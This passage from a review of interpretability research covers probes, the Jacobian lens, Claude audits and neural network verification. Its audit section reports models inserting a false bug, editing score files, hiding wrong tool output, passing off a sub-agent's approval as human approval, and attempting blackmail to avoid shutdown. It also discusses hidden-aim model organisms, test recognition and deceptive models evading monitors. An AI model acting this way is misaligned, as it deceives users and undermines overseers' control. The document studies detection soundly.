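The researchers then changed details that should not affect the right answer, such as the currency or the wording. They chose changes that made the model less accurate. The table shows one change for each task and, for confidence, the best of the four versions they tried.

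| Change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Last-token probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag: different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| IOI: names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| RAVEL: different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| MMLU: distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
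| UnlearnHP: rephrased prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes tested, and its average discrimination was about 14% higher than that of earlier methods. The last-token probe was much less dependable. It scored 0.82 on IOI with the original sentences but 0.44 with rephrased ones, which is worse than guessing. The probe had evidently learned something that correlated with right answers only in the original wording.

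The advantage can depend on how the researchers compare answers. For the change of currency, counterfactual simulation scored 0.86 when they extracted the model's answer from its output. When they compared only the first few tokens of the output, it scored 0.62, about the same as confidence.

Balanced test sets also make any error detector look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If 91% of answers are right, as on the PriceTag questions in another currency, 1,000 answers include 90 wrong ones. The detector would flag 72 of those and 182 right answers, so 72% of its warnings would be false alarms.

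The largest practical obstacle is that someone must already know roughly how the model solves the task. For MMLU, which ranges from abstract algebra to international law, Huang and colleagues could describe only how the model picks a multiple-choice option. On familiar MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation (0.79) did slightly worse than confidence (0.81). But the researchers regard the results on altered questions as evidence that even partial knowledge of a mechanism helps.

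The search for Q also assumes that V lies along straight directions, which isn't always true. Where inserting V controlled the answer more reliably, V usually predicted errors better too, but this no longer held once control was nearly perfect. In some early layers, V strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes V correctly there even when its final answer is wrong.

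### Must the model use the feature?

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features a model uses to reach its answers can reliably predict how it will behave. Li and colleagues think researchers put too much weight on causal tests. They note that geneticists have used correlations to link red hair with tolerance of painkillers. Editing a single gene can disrupt unrelated processes and mislead the experimenter, and they see no reason mechanisms in a neural network should be easier to isolate.

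Much of this disagreement comes from the two groups predicting different things. Li and colleagues predict which rule a whole model has learned by comparing it with other models that had similar training. A by-product of learning the rule can be a good sign of it even if the by-product serves no purpose. Huang and colleagues predict which of one model's answers are right. A by-product that is always present in the model can't separate right answers from wrong ones, and one that varies with the wording may mislead, as the last-token probe did on IOI.

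The groups do disagree about whether *only* features the model uses can be reliable. The heads in the question-forming models seem to be a counterexample, since they carried some information about the rule but ablating them had almost no effect. However, Li and colleagues themselves warn that an ablation with no effect is weak evidence that a part is unimportant. The sign-matching heads are a better counterexample because ablating them had the opposite effect to the one expected, but that result depends on sorting the heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. "Only" therefore seems too strong, but Li and colleagues have not shown that correlational signs would be as dependable as V when the wording or currency changes.

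They also raise a problem for causal methods, because a part's importance on familiar inputs poorly predicted its importance on unfamiliar ones. Counterfactual simulation partly avoids this problem by checking V again for every new question, but it still finds V using familiar questions and inserts V only into familiar ones.

The distinction matters more for control than for prediction. An engineer who wanted a model to follow the nesting rule might strengthen its sign-matching heads, because models that follow the rule tend to have them. According to the ablations, strengthening those heads could make the model follow the rule less.

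### A failure found by inspection

Knowledge of a mechanism can also suggest where a model will fail. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. This is harder for a language model than for a person, because the model receives tokens without being given their lengths. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line.

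The model first adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. It represents the running count as a position on a curve that twists through about six dimensions of its activations, and represents the line width in a similar way. Some attention heads then rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the two match best when a certain number of characters remain. Several heads, each tuned to a different range, together give a precise estimate of how many characters remain. Later parts of the model compare this estimate with the length of the next word.

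Gurnee and colleagues checked this account by changing the count. They subtracted the average activation for the true count, 42, and added the average for a different count:

a_new = a − μ(42) + μ(c)

This changed whether the model started a new line, even when they altered only the six dimensions that hold the count. After finding one head that rotates the curves, they also used the account to predict that the model would need others, and they found them.

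The researchers looked for failures by examining what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. These heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one. In git diffs, which list changes to code, some of them attended instead to the symbol "@@", which marks the start of a section. It may make sense for the model to start counting from there. The researchers reasoned that "@@" might disrupt the count in ordinary prose, where it has no such meaning.

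Inserting "@@" into the passage about aluminum, without changing the length of the line, stopped the model from predicting the line break. As expected, the heads divided their attention between "@@" and the previous line break. The symbol also misled the model when it was asked directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places to check whether any odd pair would have the same effect. Most pairs changed the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. A few pairs disrupted the prediction badly, and most of these looked like code or separators. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have larger effects.

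This is a good example of what engineers hope to get from interpretability, since the researchers observed a mechanism in one kind of text and used it to find a failure in another. Still, a tester could have found this failure without looking inside the model, by trying all of the roughly 9,000 pairs of ordinary keyboard characters. Knowledge of the mechanism would be much more valuable for an eight-character trigger, which has more than 10^15 possibilities, but the researchers did not test one.

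Gurnee and colleagues also chose a favourable task. The model performs it very well, and they suspect that this is why its mechanism was so clear. They made little progress at first, using probes and patching without a dictionary of features to show them what to look for. They also left several questions open, including how the model works out the line width from several previous lines.

Even a clear account of a model's internals may hold only over the range it was developed on. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) measured how closely a model's internal representation of character counts follows an idealised helix, a curve like a coiled spring. The helix accounted for 69% of the variation for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300. The model may still represent long lines in an orderly way, but someone who assumed that the same curve continued would be wrong.

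### Judging explanations by their predictions

Several researchers now want prediction to be a standard test of interpretability work. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations of a model's internals could help evaluate it if they are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They want researchers to use what they learn from ordinary inputs to predict which other inputs will cause trouble, and to build tests from those inputs before the model is released.

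One of their examples shows why testing an explanation on familiar inputs is not enough. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that makes a translation model choose masculine words. The neuron could be responding to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men, which would be correct. Both explanations make the same predictions on the training data, but a sentence about a female doctor or a male gardener would distinguish them.

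A competition that began in 2026 applies this kind of test to much more capable models. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes using problems and models from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems that solve difficult mathematics. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solved it and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still succeed after the change.

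The organisers write each problem as a template, so that a computer can change the details and recalculate the answer. One template asks for a length inside a triangle, and the computer varies the lengths of the triangle's three sides. If the model solves the original but fails on most of the altered versions, its success does not count as robust. The organisers leave out unclear cases, such as problems that the model solves only on some attempts.

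Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. A probe of the model's activations was right 58% of the time (± 7.5 points), barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time (± 10 points). They take both results as evidence that the task is feasible but difficult.

The competition would show that internals help only if the best entry that uses them beats the best one that doesn't, because the rules allow entrants to use a model's output probabilities and other black-box statistics as well as its weights and activations. An entry could also do well by learning which models are generally robust, because the types of model in the final test also appear in the public examples. The competition's web page, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*,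 describes a version with one robust and one non-robust model for each problem, which might make this shortcut easier. The organisers plan to report results for each model separately, which should help to expose it.

The proposed final test is fairly small, with an expected 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, or about 240 cases. For an entry that is right 70% of the time, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points if the cases were independent, and larger if the models tend to fail on the same problems. The final leaderboard is scheduled for 1 December 2026.

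## Reading the internals of deployed models, and how far to rely on it

Most of the tests of whether internals predict behaviour used small models or narrow tasks. Developers also read the activations of large deployed models, mainly to monitor and audit them. A monitor checks activations while the model runs and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. In an audit, usually before release, researchers look for dangerous tendencies and for the causes of odd behaviour in tests.

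### A probe as a monitor

The simplest monitor is a linear probe, which gives each activation h a score

s = w·h + b

and raises an alarm when s passes a chosen threshold. The numbers w and b come from labelled examples. The usual method, logistic regression, converts each score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b until the correct labels are as probable as possible. Suppose activations have two dimensions and training gives w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A prompt with activation (2, 1) scores 2, a probability of 88% that it is harmful. A prompt at (0, 1) scores −2, or 12%. This costs very little, because the model has already computed the activations.

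In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained such a probe on Gemma 2 9B to detect users who wanted help with something harmful. They counted a prompt as harmful even if a jailbreak disguised it, and whether or not the model refused. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The training set had 4,046 prompts. For the out-of-distribution test, they took 3,850 prompts from other datasets and added two jailbreaks and two harmless disguises that were absent from the training data.

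The probe's discrimination score was 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The result surprised the researchers, who concluded that developers could already use linear probes as monitors that need little computation.

Part of this success came from careful preparation. In an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by looking for question marks. The researchers found this shortcut and removed it before the final test. They also chose the unfamiliar jailbreaks themselves, and it is much harder for a probe to withstand an attacker who searches for prompts it misses.

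Harmful prompts are also rare in ordinary use. Suppose a probe catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a million prompts will produce 99 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones. A company couldn't ban users based on these alarms, but it could use the probe as a first filter and run a slower, more expensive check on the 5,100 or so flagged prompts instead of all million.

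Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability work on language models and took part in the study, doubts that such scores will hold in general. He has said he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence in detecting things out-of-distribution on new generations of models.

### Why sparse autoencoders did worse

DeepMind's researchers set out to test sparse autoencoders and used the linear probe as a baseline. They expected an autoencoder to help with unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features seemed less likely to learn shortcuts than one that uses every number in the activation.

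Instead, the best single feature could not separate harmful from harmless prompts even in the training data. With about 20 features, the probe was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, the score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Someone who checked only familiar data would have thought almost nothing was missing.

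Smith and colleagues could not determine why the few-feature probes failed. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. If so, even a perfect autoencoder would not isolate it. Or the autoencoder may have missed some of the right concepts. It may also have had features for the shortcuts, in which case training the probe would not have favored the right concepts over them.

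That result comes from one task, but other work agrees. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on a wide range of datasets and found that, on average, autoencoder probes did worse than ordinary logistic regression. Smith and colleagues say that the autoencoders' rare wins came mostly when many of the labels were wrong. A post on the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, reports that promising early results kept disappearing once the team found a strong enough simple baseline. However, an Anthropic study found autoencoders slightly better at detecting misuse of biology, because they made it easier to combine evidence from the whole prompt.

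Sparse autoencoders helped find faults in the data. They revealed the question-mark shortcut because one of the best features for separating the two sets of prompts responded to question marks. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults with simpler tools. The DeepMind team's results favoured another way of reading activations over sparse autoencoders, and the team afterwards gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

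### Words the model might say

A probe can only detect what somebody chose to look for, but auditors also want to find problems they haven't thought of. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents a tool for this, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For any activation, it lists the words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, immediately or later.

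The lens starts from a matrix for each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h_ℓ(t)

Here h_ℓ(t) is the activation at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h_final(t′) is the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in the first affects the second. The researchers average it over many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ, and then by the matrix the model uses to choose words, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

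Averaging across texts separates a general tendency to produce a word from an effect specific to one text. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the later score for "orange" by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 in three texts. The average of 0.3 suggests that the direction represents oranges. If the effects were 0.6, −0.5 and −0.1, the average would be zero.

In the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise, and in the last few they show the next word. In between, they often include words for things that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. It wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" before the model had finished reading the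 message. With 1,000 mg, a standard dose, it showed "safe".

These directions also affect what the model says. When asked to think of a sport and name it, Sonnet 4.5 answered "Soccer". After the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, it answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

Nanda reviews the work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He considers the evidence overwhelming that models store intermediate results in such a form. His group repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model, with mixed success. Swapping directions only weakly affected what the model reported, and the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because Qwen is less capable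 or because the replication contained mistakes.

The lens can show only concepts that have their own token. Nanda's group found that some Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared when Qwen read ambiguous sentences. A model without such a token might process ambiguity in the same way without the lens showing it.

### What audits of Claude found

Anthropic's researchers applied the lens to transcripts from their tests of three Claude models. The table lists the cases from Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

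| Model | What it did | Words in the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Ignored fabricated search results and reported invented findings instead | "fake", "injection", "fraud" |
| Opus 4.6 | Failed to find a software bug and decided to insert a false one | "panic", "fake" |
| Opus 4.6 | Edited a file of scores instead of improving the system being scored | "manipulation", "realistic" |
| Opus 4.6 | Replaced a tool's wrong output without telling the user | "hiding", "secret" |
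| Opus 4.6 | Had a sub-agent approve its action, then treated this as human approval | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" |

In most of these cases the transcript already showed the misbehaviour. The readings helped distinguish mistakes from actions that the model had represented as deceptive. They were most informative for Opus 4.5, which seems to have treated the search results as a prompt injection, meaning text planted to manipulate it. Nanda writes that he would not have thought of this explanation on first reading the transcript. Because these examples were selected, they do not show how often the lens yields nothing useful or suggests a false explanation.

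The third model, Sonnet 4.5, was tested in the role of an assistant with access to a company's email. It learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that day and that he was having an affair. As the model read them, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat". It also showed "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model recognised the situation as artificial.

Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for about 30 words of the second kind and ran the test another 180 times, 30 for each of six versions of the prompt. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of the altered runs (7%), compared with none of the 180 original runs. In most of the altered runs it still refused, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

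The experiment gives some idea of how much a model's good behaviour in a test can depend on recognising that it is being tested. Nanda cautions that removing the direction for "fake" could simply stop the model from writing the word, and whether it writes that the situation is a test may affect what it does next. The unaltered runs help to check this, because in about 52 of them the model did not mention a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of those. If each had carried the 7% chance of blackmail seen in the altered runs, the probability of no attempts would have been only about 2%. The runs shared six prompts, so they were not fully independent, but removing the direction probably changed more than the model's choice of words.

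The lens also led to a new kind of training. If models reason with representations of things they might say, training a model on what it would say if interrupted should also change its behaviour when it is not interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved without interruption, and removing the new representations largely undid the improvement. Nanda thinks other theories could have suggested the same method, so he counts the result as weak evidence for the account behind the lens.

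### Models with known faults

To measure whether a method finds hidden aims, researchers need models whose hidden aims they know. Gurnee and colleagues used two such models built by other teams.

One model had learned to believe that the automatic graders used in its training had certain biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, and to satisfy those biases while concealing that it was doing so. At the start of the model's answers, the lens's top 25 words regularly included "reward" or "bias", even for questions like "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim. The logit lens, a simpler method that skips the matrix J, showed neither word for the model with the hidden aim.

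The other model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, first from documents that described ways to cheat and then through reinforcement learning. On 40 ordinary programming requests, words such as "secretly" and "trick" appeared as the model began its answer. These words were essentially absent from a version without this training.

The words were already common after training on the documents alone, before reinforcement learning taught the model to cheat on a large share of tasks. They may therefore partly reflect what the model had read about, and any model trained on articles about deception could produce similar false alarms. Later safety training made the words less common but did not remove them. The lens showed no sign of the problem in requests unrelated to programming. This fits the model's behaviour, since its remaining faults were specific to programming, but an auditor who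 tried only ordinary conversation would have missed the problem.

Implanted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Nanda suspects that narrow training makes a model represent the subject of that training whatever the prompt. A tendency that arose gradually during ordinary training might not leave such a constant trace.

### Translating activations into sentences

Other methods produce whole sentences. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, announced in May 2026, use a version of Claude trained to describe Claude's activations in ordinary text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as what goal that model is pursuing. Sentences can express ideas that have no single token, and an auditor doesn't have to guess how a list of words fits together.

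These descriptions can also be wrong in a way that is hard to notice. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger Yogesh quotes two admissions from Anthropic's account of natural language autoencoders: nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of the description, and the translator might "describe structure that is not actually present". Suppose an activation represents only an email, an executive and a shutdown. A translator trained on many stories about AI safety tests might add that the model suspects a test. That claim would sound plausible and could be true, but the activation would not be evidence for it.

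How often this happens is hard to measure, because there is usually no independent record of what an activation represents. Gurnee and colleagues gave several of these tools to an automated auditing agent and compared its findings. In Nanda's summary, the J-lens did somewhat better than sparse autoencoders. It did about as well as natural language autoencoders in some settings, but much worse at explaining cheating or unexpected switches between languages. However, the reference answers relied on natural language autoencoders and may contain their errors. A finding is more convincing when two methods agree on it, but the J-lens and the translators both depend on how a model represents words, so they may sometimes make the same mistake.

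### The dispute over what readings can support

Researchers were arguing about the value of this work well before these tools existed. In the 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie complained that researchers used interpretability to explain phenomena that others had already discovered by testing. Segerie thought that if DeepMind ever announced that it had caught a model deceiving people, the discovery would probably have come mostly from ordinary prompting.

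Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a much more hopeful view in a 2025 essay. He called for greater investment in interpretability and thought that something like an MRI scan for AI might be possible within five to ten years. Such a scan could test whether a model is dangerous. A capable, deceptive model could give testers the answers they wanted, so its outputs might look like those of a safe model, but faking its activations would presumably be much harder.

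Nanda once accepted this argument but publicly rejected it in 2025. He agrees that testing outputs has serious flaws but thinks people overlook equally serious ones in reading internals. He expects that, without a breakthrough, neither approach will provide highly reliable safeguards against systems far more intelligent than people. He suggests a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe as a rough standard for "highly reliable". He still wants developers to read internals as one layer of protection among several, especially for the less capable systems that will come first. He also accepts that large numbers of AI systems doing research might one day find methods that people have not.

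In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) object to trying to explain a network by its parts. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They also cite methods that looked good at first. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly decided a network's answer, but they barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers. A neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried another dataset. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from over a decade of work have been "roughly nonexistent".

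The list also includes DeepMind's result on sparse autoencoders, but the linear probe that outperformed them also uses a model's activations. So does representation engineering, which Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. This approach looks for meaningful patterns across many neurons and uses them to monitor or steer a model. Their argument is therefore against explaining networks neuron by neuron or circuit by circuit, and is compatible with relying on internals in other ways.

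In December 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was turning to what it called pragmatic interpretability. The team now judges its work by progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems chosen to stand in for real safety problems. The test on harmful prompts was an early example. Yogesh argued in 2026 that this approach combines the disadvantages of two others, because researchers do the extra work of studying internals but have to compete with simpler methods that avoid it. In Yogesh's account, projects that improve a score survive at the expense of projects that would have taught people how models work. Yogesh would prefer researchers to commit either to understanding models or to improving the score.

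### Can a clean reading show that a model is safe?

Finding no worrying representation in a model does not show that the model will never deceive. Segerie's essay quotes an argument by Evan Hubinger that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception during a test, just as a robot that cleans a factory need not have a plan for what to do in a jungle. Such a model might not work out that it could seize power until it had the chance, so even a perfect reading of its activations before then would find no plan.

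Even a complete list of a model's features would not be enough to tell whether the model is dangerous. Segerie points out that a feature for guns may mean only that the model can recognise one. The dangerous properties are abilities and tendencies that arise from many harmless features together. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all strategic reasoning passes through the representations their lens can read, and they say that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass those representations.

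A clean reading can still be evidence. Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim. Their method detects 80% of hidden aims and raises a false alarm for 20% of sound models. If it finds nothing, the chance of a hidden aim falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 2.7%

This calculation requires a detection rate, and nobody has a good estimate of it. Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens on two implanted faults and it found signs of both, but a method that detects only 22% of faults would find both about 5% of the time. At that rate, a clean reading would reduce the 10% chance only to 9.8%. Testing the lens on many more models with known faults would narrow the range of plausible detection rates, although the rate for natural faults could still be different.

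Nanda's case for several layers depends on how often they fail together. If output tests miss 30% of hidden aims and internal readings miss 20%, the two together miss only 6% when their failures are independent. If the output tests also miss every aim that the readings miss, the combined figure is 20%. The blackmail experiment is encouraging because the readings revealed that the model recognized the test, and such recognition is one of the main reasons output tests fail.

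### Does the unexplained part matter?

All current methods leave much of the network unexplained, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think they always will. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind may be no longer than a paragraph. An explanation that short, they argue, leaves out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Nanda has a similar worry about claims to understand 99.9% of a model, since the rest could be a long list of special rules that interact in unexpected ways.

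The size of the unexplained part of a model's activations is a poor guide to its importance. The directions that the J-lens reads account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues divided the representation of a concept into the part the lens can read and the part it can't. The readable part made up only 6–7% of the variation but had most of the effect on what the model reported. Swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the other part did so in 5%. This result supports using the lens, but it also means that a small unexplained part could have a large effect on something else.

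One reply to Nanda was that developers could run only the part of a model they understand. Someone who had explained 99.9% of a model could build a new one from the explanation and discard the rest, including any hidden mechanism for deception. Current explanations are far too inaccurate for this, as the poor match between transcoder reconstructions and the original model showed. Nanda also doubts that such a replacement would contain only what people understood, because its exact feature values could carry information that nobody had noticed.

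How much the unexplained part of a model matters depends on the claim. DeepMind's probe for harmful intent in Gemma scored 0.999, although nobody knew how the model represented that intent. A claim about average performance, like this one, needs only a good test on the right kind of data, but a claim about every case must also cover the unexplained part.

### Do internals beat output tests at the same cost?

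The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. A linear probe adds a few thousand multiplications per token to the billions the model already performs, whereas a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of computation to train. The J-lens needs less than an autoencoder, and Nanda found that it worked well with as few as ten short texts instead of 1,000. His group built a rough version for a model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight specialised chips.

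There is less evidence about how well each method works for its cost. DeepMind compared two ways of reading activations, but did not compare them with a second language model that reads the prompt and judges whether it is harmful, which is the obvious alternative for a company choosing a monitor. A second model would probably cost far more per prompt than a probe, but could be worth it if it made fewer mistakes on disguised requests.

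The audits relied heavily on output tests. The misbehaviour of Opus 4.6 was visible in its actions, so the lens mainly helped to explain it. The model that tried to please its graders is a better case for reading internals. Many researchers had originally spent a good deal of time finding its hidden aim, while the words "reward" and "bias" in the J-lens readings pointed straight to it. However, Gurnee and colleagues already knew which words to look for. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to notice them among dozens of others, most of them ordinary ones like "chat" and "assistant".

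Nanda thinks that, for current models, monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it answers is easier than reading its internals. Hard problems take more steps than a model can perform while producing a single word, so it has to write some of them out. As models become able to perform more steps per word, he expects the written reasoning to reveal less and reading internals to become a more important backup.

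The dispute over proxy tasks is partly about this comparison. Smith and colleagues argue that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find useful tasks on which they beat simple methods. That is a fair test for a monitor, which only has to catch harmful prompts with little compute. Yogesh's objection is stronger when the aim is to predict what a model will do on untried inputs. A proxy task scores a method only on inputs that somebody has collected, so a simple signal that works on those inputs may score higher than an explanation that would have held for the others.

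## Calculating behaviour from the weights: proofs and estimates

A network's weights determine its output for every input, including inputs that nobody has collected. Some researchers therefore try to calculate a network's behaviour from its weights, without running it on samples or relying on a person's interpretation of its parts. They can either prove a limit that is certain to hold or estimate a figure that is probably close.

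### Passing bounds through a small network

Suppose a tiny network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

ReLU, a common step in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. She can't test every input, but she knows that x₁ − x₂ always lies between −1 and 1. So h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2.

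This bound is correct but too loose, because h₁ and h₂ are never positive together. She can tighten it by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is 0. Otherwise, h₁ is 0. In both cases, y is at most 1.

She could also use straight lines as bounds. When z = x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (1 + z)/2 and ReLU(−z) is at most (1 − z)/2. Adding the two lines cancels z and shows that y is at most 1, without splitting.

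Straight-line bounds are rarely this exact in larger networks, so verification tools combine them with splitting. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which works this way.

Splitting can require a huge amount of computation. Each ReLU is either on or off, so 300 of them allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Tools can skip most combinations when the bounds show that a ReLU is always on or always off. A wider range of inputs leaves more ReLUs undecided, so the amount of computation depends on the range as well as the network.

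### What verification tools can check

A verification tool needs a property stated mathematically, as a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. For an image classifier, the property might be that the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than ε. A proof of this property covers only slight variations of one photograph. Nobody has a comparable formula for "the chatbot never gives harmful medical advice".

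The 2026 competition included small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, vision transformers, and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. VGG-16's weights take up roughly half a gigabyte, compared with terabytes for a leading language model. The tools did not necessarily solve every problem about VGG-16, and even a large network can be easy to verify over a small enough range of inputs. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

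The competition's scoring strongly discourages false proofs. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, running out of time earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150. The time limits for a set of problems can total at most six hours, which allows, for example, 3.6 minutes for each of 100 problems.

Rounding complicates even a correct proof, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic and computers round numbers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that fell outside the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another found a counterexample, and both could count as correct. From 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the limits exactly. The result in borderline cases can still depend on which software runs the network.

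### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Most verification tools use only a network's architecture and weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues also used an explanation of how the network works. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and a different random seed, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The task has about 16.8 million possible inputs (64⁴), few enough to check them all.

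The head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so for the input 12, 40, 7, 25 nearly all the attention goes to 40.

Gross and colleagues used this structure to prove a minimum accuracy without checking every input. In one proof, they showed that a model that is right on certain simpler sequences must also be right on mixtures of them. To cover (12, 40, 7, 25), they could check sequences such as (12, 40, 12, 25) and (7, 40, 7, 25). In shorter proofs, they also used the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size, so they grouped all the numbers well below the largest one and assumed the worst case for each group.

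The table gives averages over the 151 models. The third column shows how many separate numbers are still needed to describe a model's behaviour, given the proof's account of its structure, so a lower count means a fuller explanation.

| Proof | Calculations | Unexplained numbers | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.9% |
| Check simpler sequences | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
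| Group the smaller numbers, with careful bounds on sums | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Group the smaller numbers, with cruder bounds on sums | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |

Fuller explanations generally allowed shorter proofs, but the shorter proofs guaranteed less. The guarantees also depended on how accurate the explanation was. Some proofs treated attention as depending only on a number's size, which was closer to the truth for some models than for others. The closer it was, the higher the guaranteed accuracy tended to be, even among proofs of equal length. In the clearest case, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy.

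*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation. Unlike an average faithfulness score, a proof must account for the worst effect the unexplained parts could have.

That allowance is also the main obstacle to proofs for larger models. Suppose a calculation ignores 100 small terms, each equal to 0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.1. A proof that can't rule out all the signs being the same must allow for a total of 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5 in the calculation, the model will almost always be correct, but the proof will fail.

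Gross and colleagues found that multiplying several approximate matrices could increase such errors by orders of magnitude. One of the cruder proofs guaranteed only about 57 right answers among the 16.8 million inputs. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors cancel out, and suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens.

Even the 95.3% guarantee covers only average accuracy. It allows for nearly 800,000 wrong answers, although the models gave about 13,000 on average.

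### Why a rare event needs so many samples

If a model fails on one input in a billion, a tester needs about a billion random inputs, on average, to see one failure. By the rule of three, it takes about three billion random tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion.

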